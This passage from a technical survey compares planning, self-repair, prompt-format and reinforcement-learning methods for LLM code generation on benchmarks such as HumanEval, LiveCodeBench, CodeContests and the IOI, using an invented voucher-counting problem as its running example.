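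More detailed error messages did not reliably help. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, because repairs resemble the draft more closely when the message describes exactly which test failed and how. The loss matters little with three attempts and more with a hundred. With a budget of 100 programs from Llama 3.1 70B and ten submissions, starting again worked better than continuing a chain past three attempts.

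### Using the samples before and after coding

AlphaCodium is the best-known early system that combines restating, planning and repair. Ridnik, Kredo and Friedman (2024), in *Code Generation with AlphaCodium*, built it as a fixed series of requests to one model:

1. Describe the problem in bullet points, including its goal, inputs, outputs and rules.
2. Explain why each sample input leads to its output.
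3. Describe two or three possible solutions in ordinary language and rank them.
4. Invent six to eight further tests.
5. Write a program for one of the solutions and run it on the tests, trying again until a program passes or the tries run out. The program that comes closest becomes the base.
6. Repair the base program on the sample tests, and then on the invented ones.

Step 3 ranks the solutions without settling on one, so the system can move to another if the top-ranked one fails. Step 4 is based on the observation that a model can work out the answer to a small case without knowing a fast algorithm for large ones.

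Some invented tests will be wrong. For the voucher problem, a model might write a test with three 3-coin items and a 6-coin voucher and give the expected answer as 2 ways, when it is 3. A correct program would then fail the test, and the model might break it while trying to make it pass. AlphaCodium limits this with "test anchors". Every test the program has passed becomes an anchor, and the system rejects any repair that fails an anchor. The system would accept a repair that makes the program print 2 for the bad test only if the program still printed 3 for the original sample.

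With five submissions per problem, AlphaCodium raised the share of problems GPT-4 solved from 19% with a direct prompt to 44% on the 107 CodeContests validation problems, and from 12% to 29% on the 165 test problems. On the test problems, GPT-3.5 went from 8% to 17% and DeepSeek-33B from 12% to 24%. AlphaCodium made 15 to 20 requests per submission, or about 100 per problem, while the direct prompt needed five. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the steps and how much from the extra computation. Ridnik and colleagues report that polishing a single prompt, or a chain of prompts that never runs any code, made no significant difference, which suggests that most of the gain came from running the programs.

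In *Planning-Driven Programming*, Lei, Chang and colleagues (2024) use the visible tests earlier, to check the plan before the model writes any code. The model writes a plan in the self-planning style and works through it on each visible test, noting the result of every step. If the final result differs from the expected output, the model revises the plan. It then reviews the intermediate results and writes the program.

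The worked results also help with repair. For the voucher sample, the correct plan gives look-ups of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. With a print statement added to each line, the faulty draft would show 0, 1, 1, 2 and 1. The model can compare the two lists and trace the fault to the third price, instead of guessing from a total of 5 where 3 was expected.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one final submission. The repair-only method is LDB, a debugger that runs the program block by block and shows the model the values of its variables.

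| Model and test set | Direct | Self-planning | Repair only (LDB) | Checked plan and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, HumanEval | 74.4 | 77.4 | 82.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5, MBPP | 67.4 | 69.2 | 72.4 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval with extra tests | 81.7 | – | 81.7 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4o, APPS (139 problems) | 41.7 | – | 53.2 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4o, CodeContests (150 problems) | 28.0 | – | 29.3 | 34.7 |

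On CodeContests, the 6.7-point gain over direct generation amounts to ten more problems solved. The workflow allows up to 12 rounds on the plan and another 12 on the code, so "one submission" can involve a good deal of computation.

Lei and colleagues tested the workflow with each half removed in turn. With GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, the score fell from 89.0% to 86.0% without the plan and its check, and to 79.9% without repair. The version without repair, which writes a single program from a checked plan, scored only 2.5 points more than self-planning without a check. On MBPP, removing either half had about the same effect, with scores of 73.0% without the plan and 72.2% without repair.

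Checking a plan against the samples should catch misreadings and wrong logic, but a model has to estimate the running time separately. The plan to check every pair of items gives the right answer on a list of five prices, so it would pass the samples and then exceed the time limit on a list of 200,000.

### Reasoning before, after and inside the code

These methods mostly have the model write in ordinary language before it writes code. *INC-Math* (Xiong, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this order directly, though on mathematics rather than programming. On the 1,342 hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, the model answered by reasoning in language, by writing a Python program that computes the answer, or by doing both in either order. The table gives average scores in percent.

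| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Language only | 50.6 | 18.3 |
| Code only | 36.6 | 11.7 |
| Language, then code | 47.6 | 18.4 |
| Code, then language | 50.9 | 14.9 |

GPT-4o-mini did slightly better writing the code first and explaining afterwards than the reverse, while the weaker Llama model did worse. Reasoning in language before writing code corrected 243 of GPT-4o-mini's code-only answers and made 102 correct ones wrong. Adding code after the reasoning corrected 158 of its language-only answers but made 189 correct ones wrong, often because the program repeated a mistake from the reasoning.

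This applies only partly to contest problems. In the mathematics test, the model was given the program's output and could still change its answer in the explanation. In a contest, the program is the answer, so an explanation written afterward can help only if the model then revises the code.

The order can also matter in training. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought in Code Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on examples with the code before the explanation did 9.86% better, in relative terms, than models trained with the explanation first. An explanation that comes after a program cannot guide that program, so the benefit must come from what the model learned from the explanations in training.

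A model can also reason in the middle of the code. *Think Anywhere in Code Generation* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many difficulties show up only during implementation, after the initial planning. The paper's model reasons briefly at the start, writes code, and can pause anywhere, even halfway through a statement, to reason between two special markers. Software deletes this reasoning before the program runs. In the voucher program, the model could pause just before adding to the answer to work out whether the current price is already in the table.

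Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did not do this well when simply asked, so Jiang, Zhang and colleagues trained it. It first learned the format from about 5,000 solutions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. It then trained on 14,000 problems with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it mainly for writing programs that passed tests. The table compares pass@1 percentages, and the fourth row shows a model that was trained with similar reinforcement learning but reasoned only before the code.

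| Method | LeetCode | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct | 50.6 | 34.3 | 88.4 | 70.7 |
| Untrained, self-planning | 49.2 | 31.1 | 86.9 | 77.9 |
| Untrained, prompt to reason inside the code | 41.1 | 34.4 | 84.8 | 67.4 |
| Trained to reason before the code | 67.3 | 36.0 | 88.6 | 81.7 |
| Trained to reason before and inside the code | 69.4 | 37.2 | 91.5 | 82.9 |

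The prompt alone lowered the score on three of the four sets, including by 9.5 points on LeetCode. Most of the improvement came from training, and reasoning inside the code added between 1.2 and 2.9 points. When Jiang, Zhang and colleagues replaced the text of the pauses with meaningless filler, the LeetCode score fell from 69.4% to 67.6%, almost the same as the score of the model that reasoned only beforehand. The advantage therefore seems to come from the content of the pauses. The trained model paused most often at assignments and return statements, and generally where its next tokens were uncertain. It also wrote fewer tokens in total, because its opening reasoning was shorter.

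### Why repeated attempts fail alike

If a model strongly favours one approach to a problem, such as checking every pair, a set of 200 programs written from the same prompt will mostly use that approach with different variable names. Raising the temperature mostly changes details. Training a model to be a good chatbot may reduce variety further, because it rewards a single strong answer. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) compared DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite before and after such training. The chat-trained version solved far more problems with one attempt, but the earlier version overtook it given enough attempts.

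A small invented example shows how much variety can be worth. Suppose plan A is right for one half of a set of problems and plan B for the other half. The model writes a passing program 90% of the time from a right plan and never from a wrong one. One attempt solves 45% of the problems with either plan. With two attempts:

| How the two attempts are made | Problems solved by at least one |
|---|---|
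| Both from plan A | 0.5 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 49.5% |
| A plan picked at random each time | 1 − 0.55 × 0.55 = 69.8% |
| One from plan A, one from plan B | 90% |

Writing a second program from the same plan helps only if the first program had a coding mistake. A program from a different plan can solve problems that the first plan cannot, so the gain from adding a second plan depends on the two plans being right on different problems.

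Variety can also lower pass@1. Suppose plan B suits only a tenth of the problems, and plan A suits none of those. Trying each plan once still solves more problems than trying plan A twice, 54% against 49.5%. But a single program written from a randomly chosen plan passes only 27% of the time, compared with 45% for plan A. Zheng and colleagues measured a similar trade-off. The reasoning prompt that most improved Llama 3.1 70B's pass@100 raised it from 48.9% to 52.2% but lowered pass@1 from 16.7% to 15.7%.

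In 2022, Li, Choi and colleagues had already varied AlphaCode's prompts to obtain different programs. Each prompt included a difficulty rating and tags naming types of algorithm, and they changed these at random from one sample to the next.

A plan prompt that only refines the approach a model already tends to take should help less as attempts increase, and the 2023 self-planning study fits this. On HumanEval, planning raised code-davinci-002's pass@1 by 12 points. At pass@10, the model solved 75.0% of problems with direct generation, 68.6% with chain-of-thought and 76.3% with a plan. Planning led direct generation by only 1.3 points, and chain-of-thought, which had beaten direct generation at pass@1, trailed it.

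### Searching over plans

PlanSearch, a method by Wang, Cassano and colleagues, tries to generate plans that differ from one another. Two experiments with GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench motivated the method. In one, they had a model turn programs that had passed the tests into short descriptions in ordinary language, then gave GPT-4o-mini each description along with the problem. Even descriptions of about ten tokens raised its score considerably, and longer ones raised it further. Because the descriptions came from working programs, the experiment shows how much a correct plan helps a model write code, but not how often a model can find one.

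In the other experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote five plans for each of 75 problems and then 25 programs from every plan. For most plans, either nearly all 25 programs passed or nearly all failed, so writing more programs from the same plan changed little.

That seems to conflict with the experiment in which 19 models failed 62% of contest problems even with gold editorials. The choice of problems probably explains much of the difference. Wang, Cassano and colleagues left out every problem that GPT-4o-mini always or never solved, including those it could not implement with any plan.

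PlanSearch works as follows:

1. The model lists observations about the problem, usually three to six.
2. The system forms every combination of at most two observations, including the empty one. Four observations give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 combinations.
3. For each combination, the model derives new observations, and the system combines these in the same way.
4. For each resulting combination, the model writes a plan.
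5. The system tells the model to suppose that the plan is wrong, and the model criticises it and writes a second one.
6. The model turns each plan into pseudocode and then into Python.

For the voucher problem, the observations might be "the partner of a price x must cost t − x", "equal prices at different positions count separately" and "a sorted list is quick to search". The first two suggest a hash table of counts. The first and third suggest sorting the prices and searching for each partner, which is also fast enough. If every combination in step 2 leads to four new observations, the system produces 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 plans. In practice it usually produced 300 to 400 programs per problem. Many observations will be false, but this does no harm as long as some combination leads to a correct plan.

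Wang, Cassano and colleagues tested PlanSearch on LiveCodeBench problems published between May and September 2024. They compared it with repeated direct generation and with IdeaSearch, a two-request method much like self-planning. The table shows percentages.

| Model | Direct, 1 attempt | Direct, 200 attempts | IdeaSearch, 200 | PlanSearch, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
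| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.3 |

For the four ordinary models, writing a new plan for each attempt scored 6 to 15 points higher than making 200 direct attempts, and PlanSearch added another 3 to 7 points.

To check that variety was the cause, they had GPT-4o-mini judge whether pairs of programs used the same idea. The diversity score is

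D = 1 − (pairs with the same idea) / (all pairs)

so it is 0 if every program uses one idea and about one half if the programs divide evenly between two. Methods and models with higher scores gained more from extra attempts. A correlation of this kind cannot exclude other causes, but it agrees with the arithmetic of the two-plan example.

PlanSearch was often slightly worse than direct generation at pass@1, including for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was not clearly better until about four attempts. Each PlanSearch program took about 1,428 tokens, compared with 244 for a direct one. When both methods used the same number of tokens, PlanSearch began to outperform direct generation at around 10,000 tokens per problem, enough for seven PlanSearch programs or 41 direct ones.

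The sample tests can recover much of this for a user who can submit only a few programs. With every program that failed a sample test discarded, PlanSearch's best result reached 77.1% after 20 submissions, about what it reached after 200 without the filter. The filter also raised its pass@1 well above that of unfiltered direct generation.

PlanSearch barely improved the results of o1-mini, an early reasoning model. The model already solved 90.8% of the problems in 200 direct attempts, so the test left little room to show a gain.

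## How results depend on the prompt and output format

Whether a plan appears to help depends partly on testing choices that have little to do with planning. Studies differ in how many requests the tester sends, how much the model may write, and how software finds the program in the reply. Some of these choices change the score more than the plan does.

### One request or several, a list or prose

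In 2023, Jiang and colleagues tried their self-planning method in several formats. The table gives results for code-davinci-002 on the 156 HumanEval problems that they did not use as examples. The last column is the average number of tokens the model wrote per problem.

| Format | Solved (%) | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Code directly, no examples | 48.1 | 41.5 |
| Numbered plan, then code in a second request | 60.3 | 110.9 |
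| Numbered plan and code in one request | 62.8 | 105.9 |
| Plan in keywords only | 61.5 | 84.7 |
| Plan in continuous prose | 55.8 | 115.8 |
| Plan, then detailed comments, then code | 56.4 | 185.4 |
| A separate request for each step of the plan | 28.2 | 153.8 |
| "Let's think step by step", one request | 18.0 | 78.8 |
| "Let's think step by step", two requests | 50.6 | 381.8 |

Each problem is worth 0.64 points, so many of these gaps amount to only a few problems. The model solved four more problems when asked for the plan and the code in one request instead of two. The one-request prompt also needs examples that include code, not just plans, which may explain the gain. Cutting the plan to keywords led to two more solved problems, even though the sample plan for a function that shifts letters along the alphabet was only "Alphabet, bias 4. Latter bias, append."

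Prose plans led to seven fewer solved problems than numbered plans. Jiang and colleagues think models follow clearly separated steps more easily. They saw a similar loss of five problems when they turned the detailed comments in their chain-of-thought prompt into prose. With only one program per problem, either loss could be due to chance, but both results favor separated steps.

With detailed comments added between the plan and the code, the model solved six fewer problems. By contrast, a correct hint helps a model far more when it describes a working solution step by step than when it is one sentence long. Extra detail in a correct hint adds information, but in a plan the model writes itself, it is also another chance to make a mistake. More worked examples raised the score, from 53.2% with one example to 54.8% with two, 59.0% with four and 60.3% with eight.

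Jiang and colleagues attribute the two lowest scores to the model's inability to control where it stops. For example, a model asked only for the line of the voucher program that creates an empty table of counts might also write the loop, and the next request would then produce a second loop. Differences in reasoning are an unlikely cause, because the model had the same kind of plan when it wrote code one step at a time as it did in the 60.3% version.

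With the prompt "Let's think step by step", code-davinci-002 solved 28 problems in one request and 79 in two. The one-request replies averaged 79 tokens, well under the limit of 300, so most were probably not cut off. More likely, the model, which continues the text it receives, often wrote an explanation without a usable program after it. A second request that asks only for code would avoid this. The model also wrote almost five times as much in the two-request version, so part of the improvement may come from better reasoning. Jiang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step thinking is not the best choice for code. A tester who ran only the one-request version would conclude that the prompt lowers the score by 30 points, but with two requests it raises the score by 2.5.

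### How a good program gets lost

Chat models usually put a program in a Markdown code block, which starts and ends with a line of three backticks. The test software searches the reply for such a block, copies out the contents and runs them. The chance of passing is therefore a product:

P(pass) = P(intact) × P(pass | intact)

Asking for a plan can improve the program and still lower the score, if it also makes a complete program less likely to reach the judge.

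When the plan and the code share one reply with a length limit, a long plan can leave too few tokens for the code, and a program that stops in the middle of a line will not run. With two requests, each part can have its own limit. Wang and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens for the plan and 8,192 for the code.

A reply can also contain more than one program. Suppose a reply to the voucher problem contains a program that checks every pair, a remark that it is too slow, and then a hash-table version. Grading software will fail this reply if it takes the first block but accept it if it takes the last, as Wang and colleagues do. Taking the last block can fail if a model finishes with a small block that shows how to run the program. When GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2 returned two programs in *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts*, the researchers kept the one that the reply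 described as faster.

A model may write a complete function but never call it, so the program does nothing. In *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems*, Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues (2023) gave several models 40 introductory problems from a Japanese judging site and generated 100 programs for each. When the prompt opened with the first line of a function called `solve()`, Codex solved 14.8%. When the researchers added a line that calls the function, the score rose to 26.1%. The extra 11 points came from programs that already contained a correct solution but never ran it.

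### A plan and a proof on 315 Codeforces problems

The same questions arise with Jha and Jha's June 2026 study, *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, which tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Codeforces problems from CodeContests. The study used 15 problems for each combination of seven problem types (such as graphs, mathematics and dynamic programming) and three difficulty levels. Each model had one attempt per problem, in Python, with up to 2,048 tokens.

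GPT-4o and Claude each attempted 315 problems with two prompts. One prompt included the instruction to "Output ONLY the complete Python code inside a markdown block. No explanations." The other told the model to "write a detailed algorithmic plan and mathematical proof of your approach" and then the code. GPT-4o solved 145 problems (46.0%) with the code-only prompt and 116 (36.8%) with the plan and proof. Claude solved 196 (62.2%) with the code-only prompt and 200 (63.5%) with the plan and proof. The table shows the outcomes of the 315 programs in three of the four runs.

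| Outcome | Claude, code only | Claude, plan and proof | GPT-4o, plan and proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 196 | 200 | 116 |
| Compile error | 9 | 31 | 6 |
| Any other failure | 110 | 84 | 193 |

With the plan and proof, GPT-4o solved 61.9% of the easy problems, 39.0% of the medium ones and 9.5% of the hard ones. Claude solved 91.4%, 70.5% and 28.6%.

Jha and Jha attribute Claude's compile errors to a breakdown in formatting. Claude often wrote more than 1,000 tokens of plan and proof before the code, and they say this made it worse at following the required format. But they also acknowledge that the token limit cut off some replies, although they had chosen it to prevent that. A program that is cut off partway would also fail to compile. Rerunning the 31 failed problems with a higher limit would show how many errors came from the limit.

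The estimated effect of the plan depends on why 22 more of Claude's programs failed to compile with the plan and proof than with the code-only prompt. Among the programs that compiled, 64.1% passed with the code-only prompt (196 of 306) and 70.4% with the plan and proof (200 of 284). The 70.4% is probably too high, since the replies most likely to hit the length limit are the long ones to hard problems. Still, if all 22 additional programs would have been correct without the compile errors, Claude would have solved 222 problems, or 70.5% of the total. The plan's real effect on Claude could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to about 8 percentage points.

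GPT-4o solved 29 fewer problems with the plan and proof, and the token limit can't explain the loss because only six of its programs failed to compile. Jha and Jha blame the proof. Many contest problems have a greedy solution, which makes the best-looking choice at each step, but a greedy rule that sounds right may be wrong. For example, to fit as many meetings as possible into one room, the right rule is to always take the meeting that ends first. Always taking the shortest meeting also sounds right, but it fails with meetings from 1 to 5, 4 to 7 and 6 to 10, because the shortest is the middle one, which overlaps the other two. According to Jha and Jha, GPT-4o often wrote a false proof of a wrong rule and then coded the rule, which is a case of commitment to a wrong plan.

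A false proof may well lead to a wrong program, but their evidence for this is thin. They don't count how often it happened. They also report scores by problem type only for the plan-and-proof prompt, so we can't tell whether greedy problems suffered more than others. GPT-4o solved 13 of the 45 greedy problems and 15 of the 45 graph problems, which is hardly a difference. And since they always asked for the plan and the proof together, we can't separate the effects of the two. Hadhoud and colleagues also asked for an argument that the solution was correct, and their 19 models scored about the same with and without the self-written text.

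The tests may also have favoured direct generation. Jha and Jha ran each program on at most three public tests, although CodeContests has many more. Public tests tend to be small, so slow programs pass. Only one of the 314 failures with the plan and proof was for exceeding the time limit. They also observe that GPT-4o did well on hard mathematics problems without a plan because it used brute force. Some of those programs might fail the full tests, which might shrink the gap between the two prompts.

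Results for a single combination of problem type and difficulty are weak evidence because they depend on so few problems. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o beat Claude by four problems to two (27% to 13%) with the code-only prompt, but Claude led by three to two with the plan and proof. GPT-4o also solved none of the 15 hard dynamic programming problems, but a model that solves 15% of such problems would fail all 15 about one time in eleven. The overall comparison is much more reliable because it uses 315 problems.

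All of these problems are also older than the models, so the models may have seen published solutions in training. Jha and Jha acknowledge that they measured recall and reasoning together. A model that partly remembers a program may do better by writing it directly than by working out a proof first.

### What researchers mean by "direct"

The size of a planning effect is hard to compare across studies because their baselines differ. The table shows what the model received in each study's direct condition and how long its reply could be.

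| Study | What the model received | Token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | The problem text alone | 300 |
| Shirafuji and colleagues, for ChatGPT | The problem and an order to write only code, with no explanation | 256 |
| Jha and Jha | The problem and an order to write only code, with no explanation | 2,048 |
| Wang and colleagues | The problem and an instruction to put the code in a code block | 8,192 |

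In the 2023 self-planning study, direct generation really was direct. The model wrote 41.5 tokens on average, which is a few lines of code.

Telling a model to write only code seems to suppress even the comments inside a program, where the model could still do some reasoning. In an experiment by Shirafuji and colleagues, ChatGPT's programs averaged 0.1 comment lines, compared with 0.4 in programs by human users of the site. The researchers suspect that their ban on explanations was responsible.

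Wang and colleagues describe no such ban, so their models could reason before the final code block. They do not report reply lengths, so it isn't clear how often the models did so. If they did so often, the losses from self-written plans would not mean that models do better without any preliminary text.

Hidden reasoning in the baseline cannot explain GPT-4o's loss on the Codeforces problems, however, because Jha and Jha did forbid explanations. Measuring what a plan contributes would require at least three conditions: code only, an ordinary request with plenty of room for a long reply, and a request for a plan. Reporting the average reply length would show whether the code-only condition worked as intended.

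### Answers in a fixed format

Software that calls a language model often needs the reply in a format that another program can read. The most common is JSON, which stores data in named fields. A JSON reply to the voucher problem could begin like this:

```json
{"program": "n, t = map(int, input().split())\nprices = list(map(int, input().split()))\n..."}
```

A Python program returned inside a JSON string has to fit on one line, with `\n` for each line break and a backslash before each double quotation mark, so the model must write its code in an unusual form. Many services also offer a JSON mode, which blocks any token that would make the reply invalid JSON.

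A fixed output format can also leave no room for a plan. A model writes from left to right, so if "program" is the only field, it has to start on the code immediately, even if the prompt tells it to think step by step. Adding a "plan" field would help only if it came before the program, because otherwise the code would already be finished.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), an early study of output format restrictions, mainly found that strict formats, JSON mode in particular, can hinder reasoning but improve results on classification, where the model only has to choose a label. Looser formats generally did better on reasoning tasks and gave more consistent scores. The losses came mostly from the answers themselves rather than from replies that the software failed to read, which could be repaired by asking the model to correct its format.

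The experiments did not include contest programs, and the 2024 models had less training on structured output than current ones. But for hard programming problems, the finding supports letting the model write freely and then put its program in an ordinary code block. If another program needs JSON, a second request can convert the finished answer.

### The layout, wording and order of the statement

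The layout of the problem statement can also change the score. Shirafuji and colleagues presented their 40 introductory problems in five layouts, from the original web page code (HTML) to clean Markdown with headings. Codex solved 30.9% with the HTML and 39.9% with the Markdown. ChatGPT solved between 88.6% and 90.1% across the same layouts.

Codex was also sensitive to much smaller changes. It scored 39.9% when the Markdown text was in a docstring, the block of text that describes a Python function or program, and 27.9% when the same text was in ordinary comments. With comments, it often went on writing more of them instead of solving the problem. Adding the sentence "Write code to solve the above problem." to the docstring lowered the score to 28.4%, and removing the blank lines lowered the score by 9 points.

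In most of these failures, the model continues the prompt with the wrong kind of text. Models trained to follow instructions do this far less often, which is why layout matters less for ChatGPT. But ChatGPT scored close to the maximum on these easy problems, so its steady scores don't rule out an effect of layout on hard ones.

Wording causes a different kind of failure. *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examined short Python and Java functions written by GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B that ran but gave wrong results. For each failure, the researchers proposed a cause, changed the problem statement to remove it, and asked the model to try again. They accepted the cause if the new program passed every test.

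Misleading phrases accounted for 56.2% of the causes. One problem was to check whether two words "have the same characters", and the model's program tested whether each letter appeared equally often in both. After the researchers changed the phrase to "the same set of unique characters", the program passed. Poor or missing examples accounted for another 21.3%, and misleading function names for 4.4%. A function called `remove_duplicates` was supposed to remove every element that appears more than once, but GPT-4 kept one copy of each.

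The order of sentences accounted for 4.1%. In one case, the model had to count vowels, with "y" counting only at the end of a word. The rule about "y" came after the list of vowels, and the model applied it wrongly. When the researchers moved the rule before the list, the model wrote a correct program.

These figures probably overstate how much wording matters. The researchers knew what to clarify because they knew the correct answer and how the program had failed, whereas a user has only the original statement. Short functions also give the model little to get wrong except the meaning of the request. On contest problems, where the algorithm is the main difficulty, misreadings seem to cause only a minority of failures.

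### The language of the statement

Scores can also depend on the human language of the problem statement. In their September 2026 study, Tokumasu and colleagues gave seven models 756 AtCoder problems, 100 problems from the practice site LeetCode and 288 problems from BigCodeBench, a set of realistic Python tasks, in English, Japanese and Chinese. Where no official version existed, they machine-translated the English, and native speakers corrected the result. The table shows some of the larger differences, with scores given as the median percentage of problems solved over five runs. AtCoder's difficulty levels start at A, the easiest.

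| Model and problems | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, AtCoder level D | 50.3 | 63.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, AtCoder level B | 76.2 | 49.7 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, AtCoder level D | 52.9 | 55.0 | 58.2 |
| o3-mini, LeetCode hard | 84.4 | 62.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o, BigCodeBench | 28.8 | 57.3 | 20.1 |

Models tended to do best in a language officially supported by the site that published the problem. AtCoder publishes in Japanese and English, and LeetCode in English and Chinese. o3-mini scored 13 points higher in Japanese than in English on AtCoder's level D, but 22 points lower in Japanese on hard LeetCode problems, so its ability to read Japanese can't be the only reason for the differences. Its training data may have included the original statements along with discussions of their solutions. If so, part of the difference comes from memory, and scores on translated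 problems may better predict how the model would handle new ones.

Some of the differences are less reliable. There are only 32 hard LeetCode problems, so a gap of 22 percentage points is seven problems. GPT-4o's results on BigCodeBench are strange, since the tasks were written in English and it did twice as well in Japanese. This could happen if the test software couldn't run some of the replies.

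Translating a problem statement into the model's best language has mixed results. On AtCoder, machine translation into English changed scores by a median of +3.2 points for open-weight models and −5.3 for commercial models. Scores improved on LeetCode and BigCodeBench. AtCoder statements are more than twice as long as LeetCode's, and 74.0% of them are built around a story, compared with 21.2% on LeetCode, which gives a translator more chances to lose a condition.

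### The programming language

Results also depend on the programming language. Jiang and colleagues tested self-planning in four languages, using the same worked examples of plans for each. The table shows the percentage of problems code-davinci-002 solved.

| Language | Direct | Self-written plan | Plan from the reference code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 48.1 | 60.3 | 74.4 |
| Java | 50.6 | 61.5 | 66.7 |
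| Go | 42.9 | 53.0 | 58.3 |
| JavaScript | 53.2 | 55.8 | 60.3 |

Planning raised scores by 10 to 12 points in three of the languages but by only 2.6 in JavaScript. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people write plans with Python in mind, using its lists and dictionaries. That may explain why Python gained most, but not why JavaScript gained so little, since JavaScript has close equivalents of both.

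A correct plan can also fail when a model confuses one programming language with another. Chen, Yu and colleagues found a task in which the model had to split a text at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. It used `split` in both Java and Python. Java's `split` accepts a pattern that matches any of the three marks, but Python's ordinary `split` matches only the exact text it is given, so the Python program never divided the text into sentences.

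On contest problems, results also depend on the speed of the programming language. Python usually runs much more slowly than C++, so a plan that is only just fast enough in C++ may exceed the time limit in Python. Some judges allow Python more time. The site that Shirafuji and colleagues used gives it four seconds on a problem with a one-second limit for C++. Hadhoud and colleagues tested C++ programs against full sets of contest tests, while Jha and Jha tested Python programs against a few public tests, with five seconds for each. A plan to check every pair would be much more likely to fail in the C++ study, despite the faster language, because the tests were larger.

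## Models trained to reason before they answer

Planning prompts ask for work that a model might otherwise skip, but reasoning models do much of this work unprompted. Asked to write code for the voucher problem, a reasoning model will usually restate the task, compare methods and trace the sample before writing the program. Telling it to plan may then add nothing, and in some tests has lowered the score.

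### How training on test results produces planning

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Programming suits this method because a computer can check the answers. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes one such training run at NVIDIA. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, each consisting of reasoning followed by a C++ program. The training software runs each program on tests and gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. It then adjusts the model to make the text of the successful attempts more probable.

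In the simplest version of the method, the size and direction of the adjustment for attempt i depend on its reward r_i compared with the average of the group:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_16) / 16

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at the voucher problem pass. Each passing attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each failed attempt gets −0.25. If the model worked out only in the four passing attempts that 2 × 10^10 checks would take too long, it becomes more likely to estimate running times in future, even without being instructed to. If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every A_i is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Ficek and colleagues think this is one reason their gains from reinforcement learning were small.

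OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes what the company's early reasoning models learned from this training. The first, o1, breaks problems into parts, corrects its own errors and tries another approach when one fails. Its successor, o3, learned to test its work. When a fast program is hard to verify, o3 often writes a second program that is slow but simple, and compares the outputs of the two on small random inputs. For the voucher problem, the slow program would check every pair. It would take too long on long lists, but it would give the right count for short ones, so comparing the outputs would expose the faulty draft that pairs a 3-coin item with itself.

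The reward applies to the whole attempt, so bad reasoning also gets credit when the program happens to pass. *Correct Is Not Enough* measures how much this matters by training only a planner and leaving the coder unchanged. When the reward depended only on whether the coder's program passed, plans from the small model Qwen2.5-7B raised the coder's score on LiveCodeBench from 29.5% to 32.8%. The score reached 36.0% when half of the reward depended on the quality of the reasoning, multiplied by how much the plan improved the coder's chance of success.

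Some reasoning models learn mainly by imitation. Ficek and colleagues tested their models on the 2025 problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students with six problems worth 100 points each. Their smaller model scored 130 points with one attempt per problem. After it was trained on 1.2 million worked solutions by another reasoning model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored 280, and reinforcement learning added only another 11.

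### Hand-built strategies against trained reasoning

Systems such as AlphaCodium and PlanSearch make a model plan, draft and check through a series of requests that a person designed. OpenAI has compared a strategy of this kind with a model that had more reinforcement learning instead. For the 2024 IOI, it gave a version of o1, called o1-ioi, extra training on programming and the following procedure:

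1. Split each problem into its subtasks, which carry separate points, and write 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. Have the model write code that generates 256 random test inputs per subtask, along with code that checks whether the inputs obey the problem's limits.
3. Group the programs that give the same outputs on every input.
4. Score each group with a learned scoring function, with penalties for failing the public tests or the invented ones.
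5. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, the same number as a human contestant, starting from the hardest subtasks.

o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points, about the middle of the field. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection was worth almost 60 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi would have scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold. The model could evidently write good programs that the strategy failed to pick out.

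OpenAI later tested o3 on the same problems with a much simpler procedure. o3 wrote about a thousand programs per problem from the full statement, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken o3 the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, enough for gold. The table gives ratings from simulated Codeforces contests and the share of human competitors with lower ratings.

| System | Rating | Humans below (%) |
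|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no built-in reasoning | 808 | 11 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi, no selection strategy | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail public tests | 2092 | 96 |
| o1-ioi, complete strategy | 2214 | 98 |
| o3, no hand-built strategy | 2724 | 99.8 |

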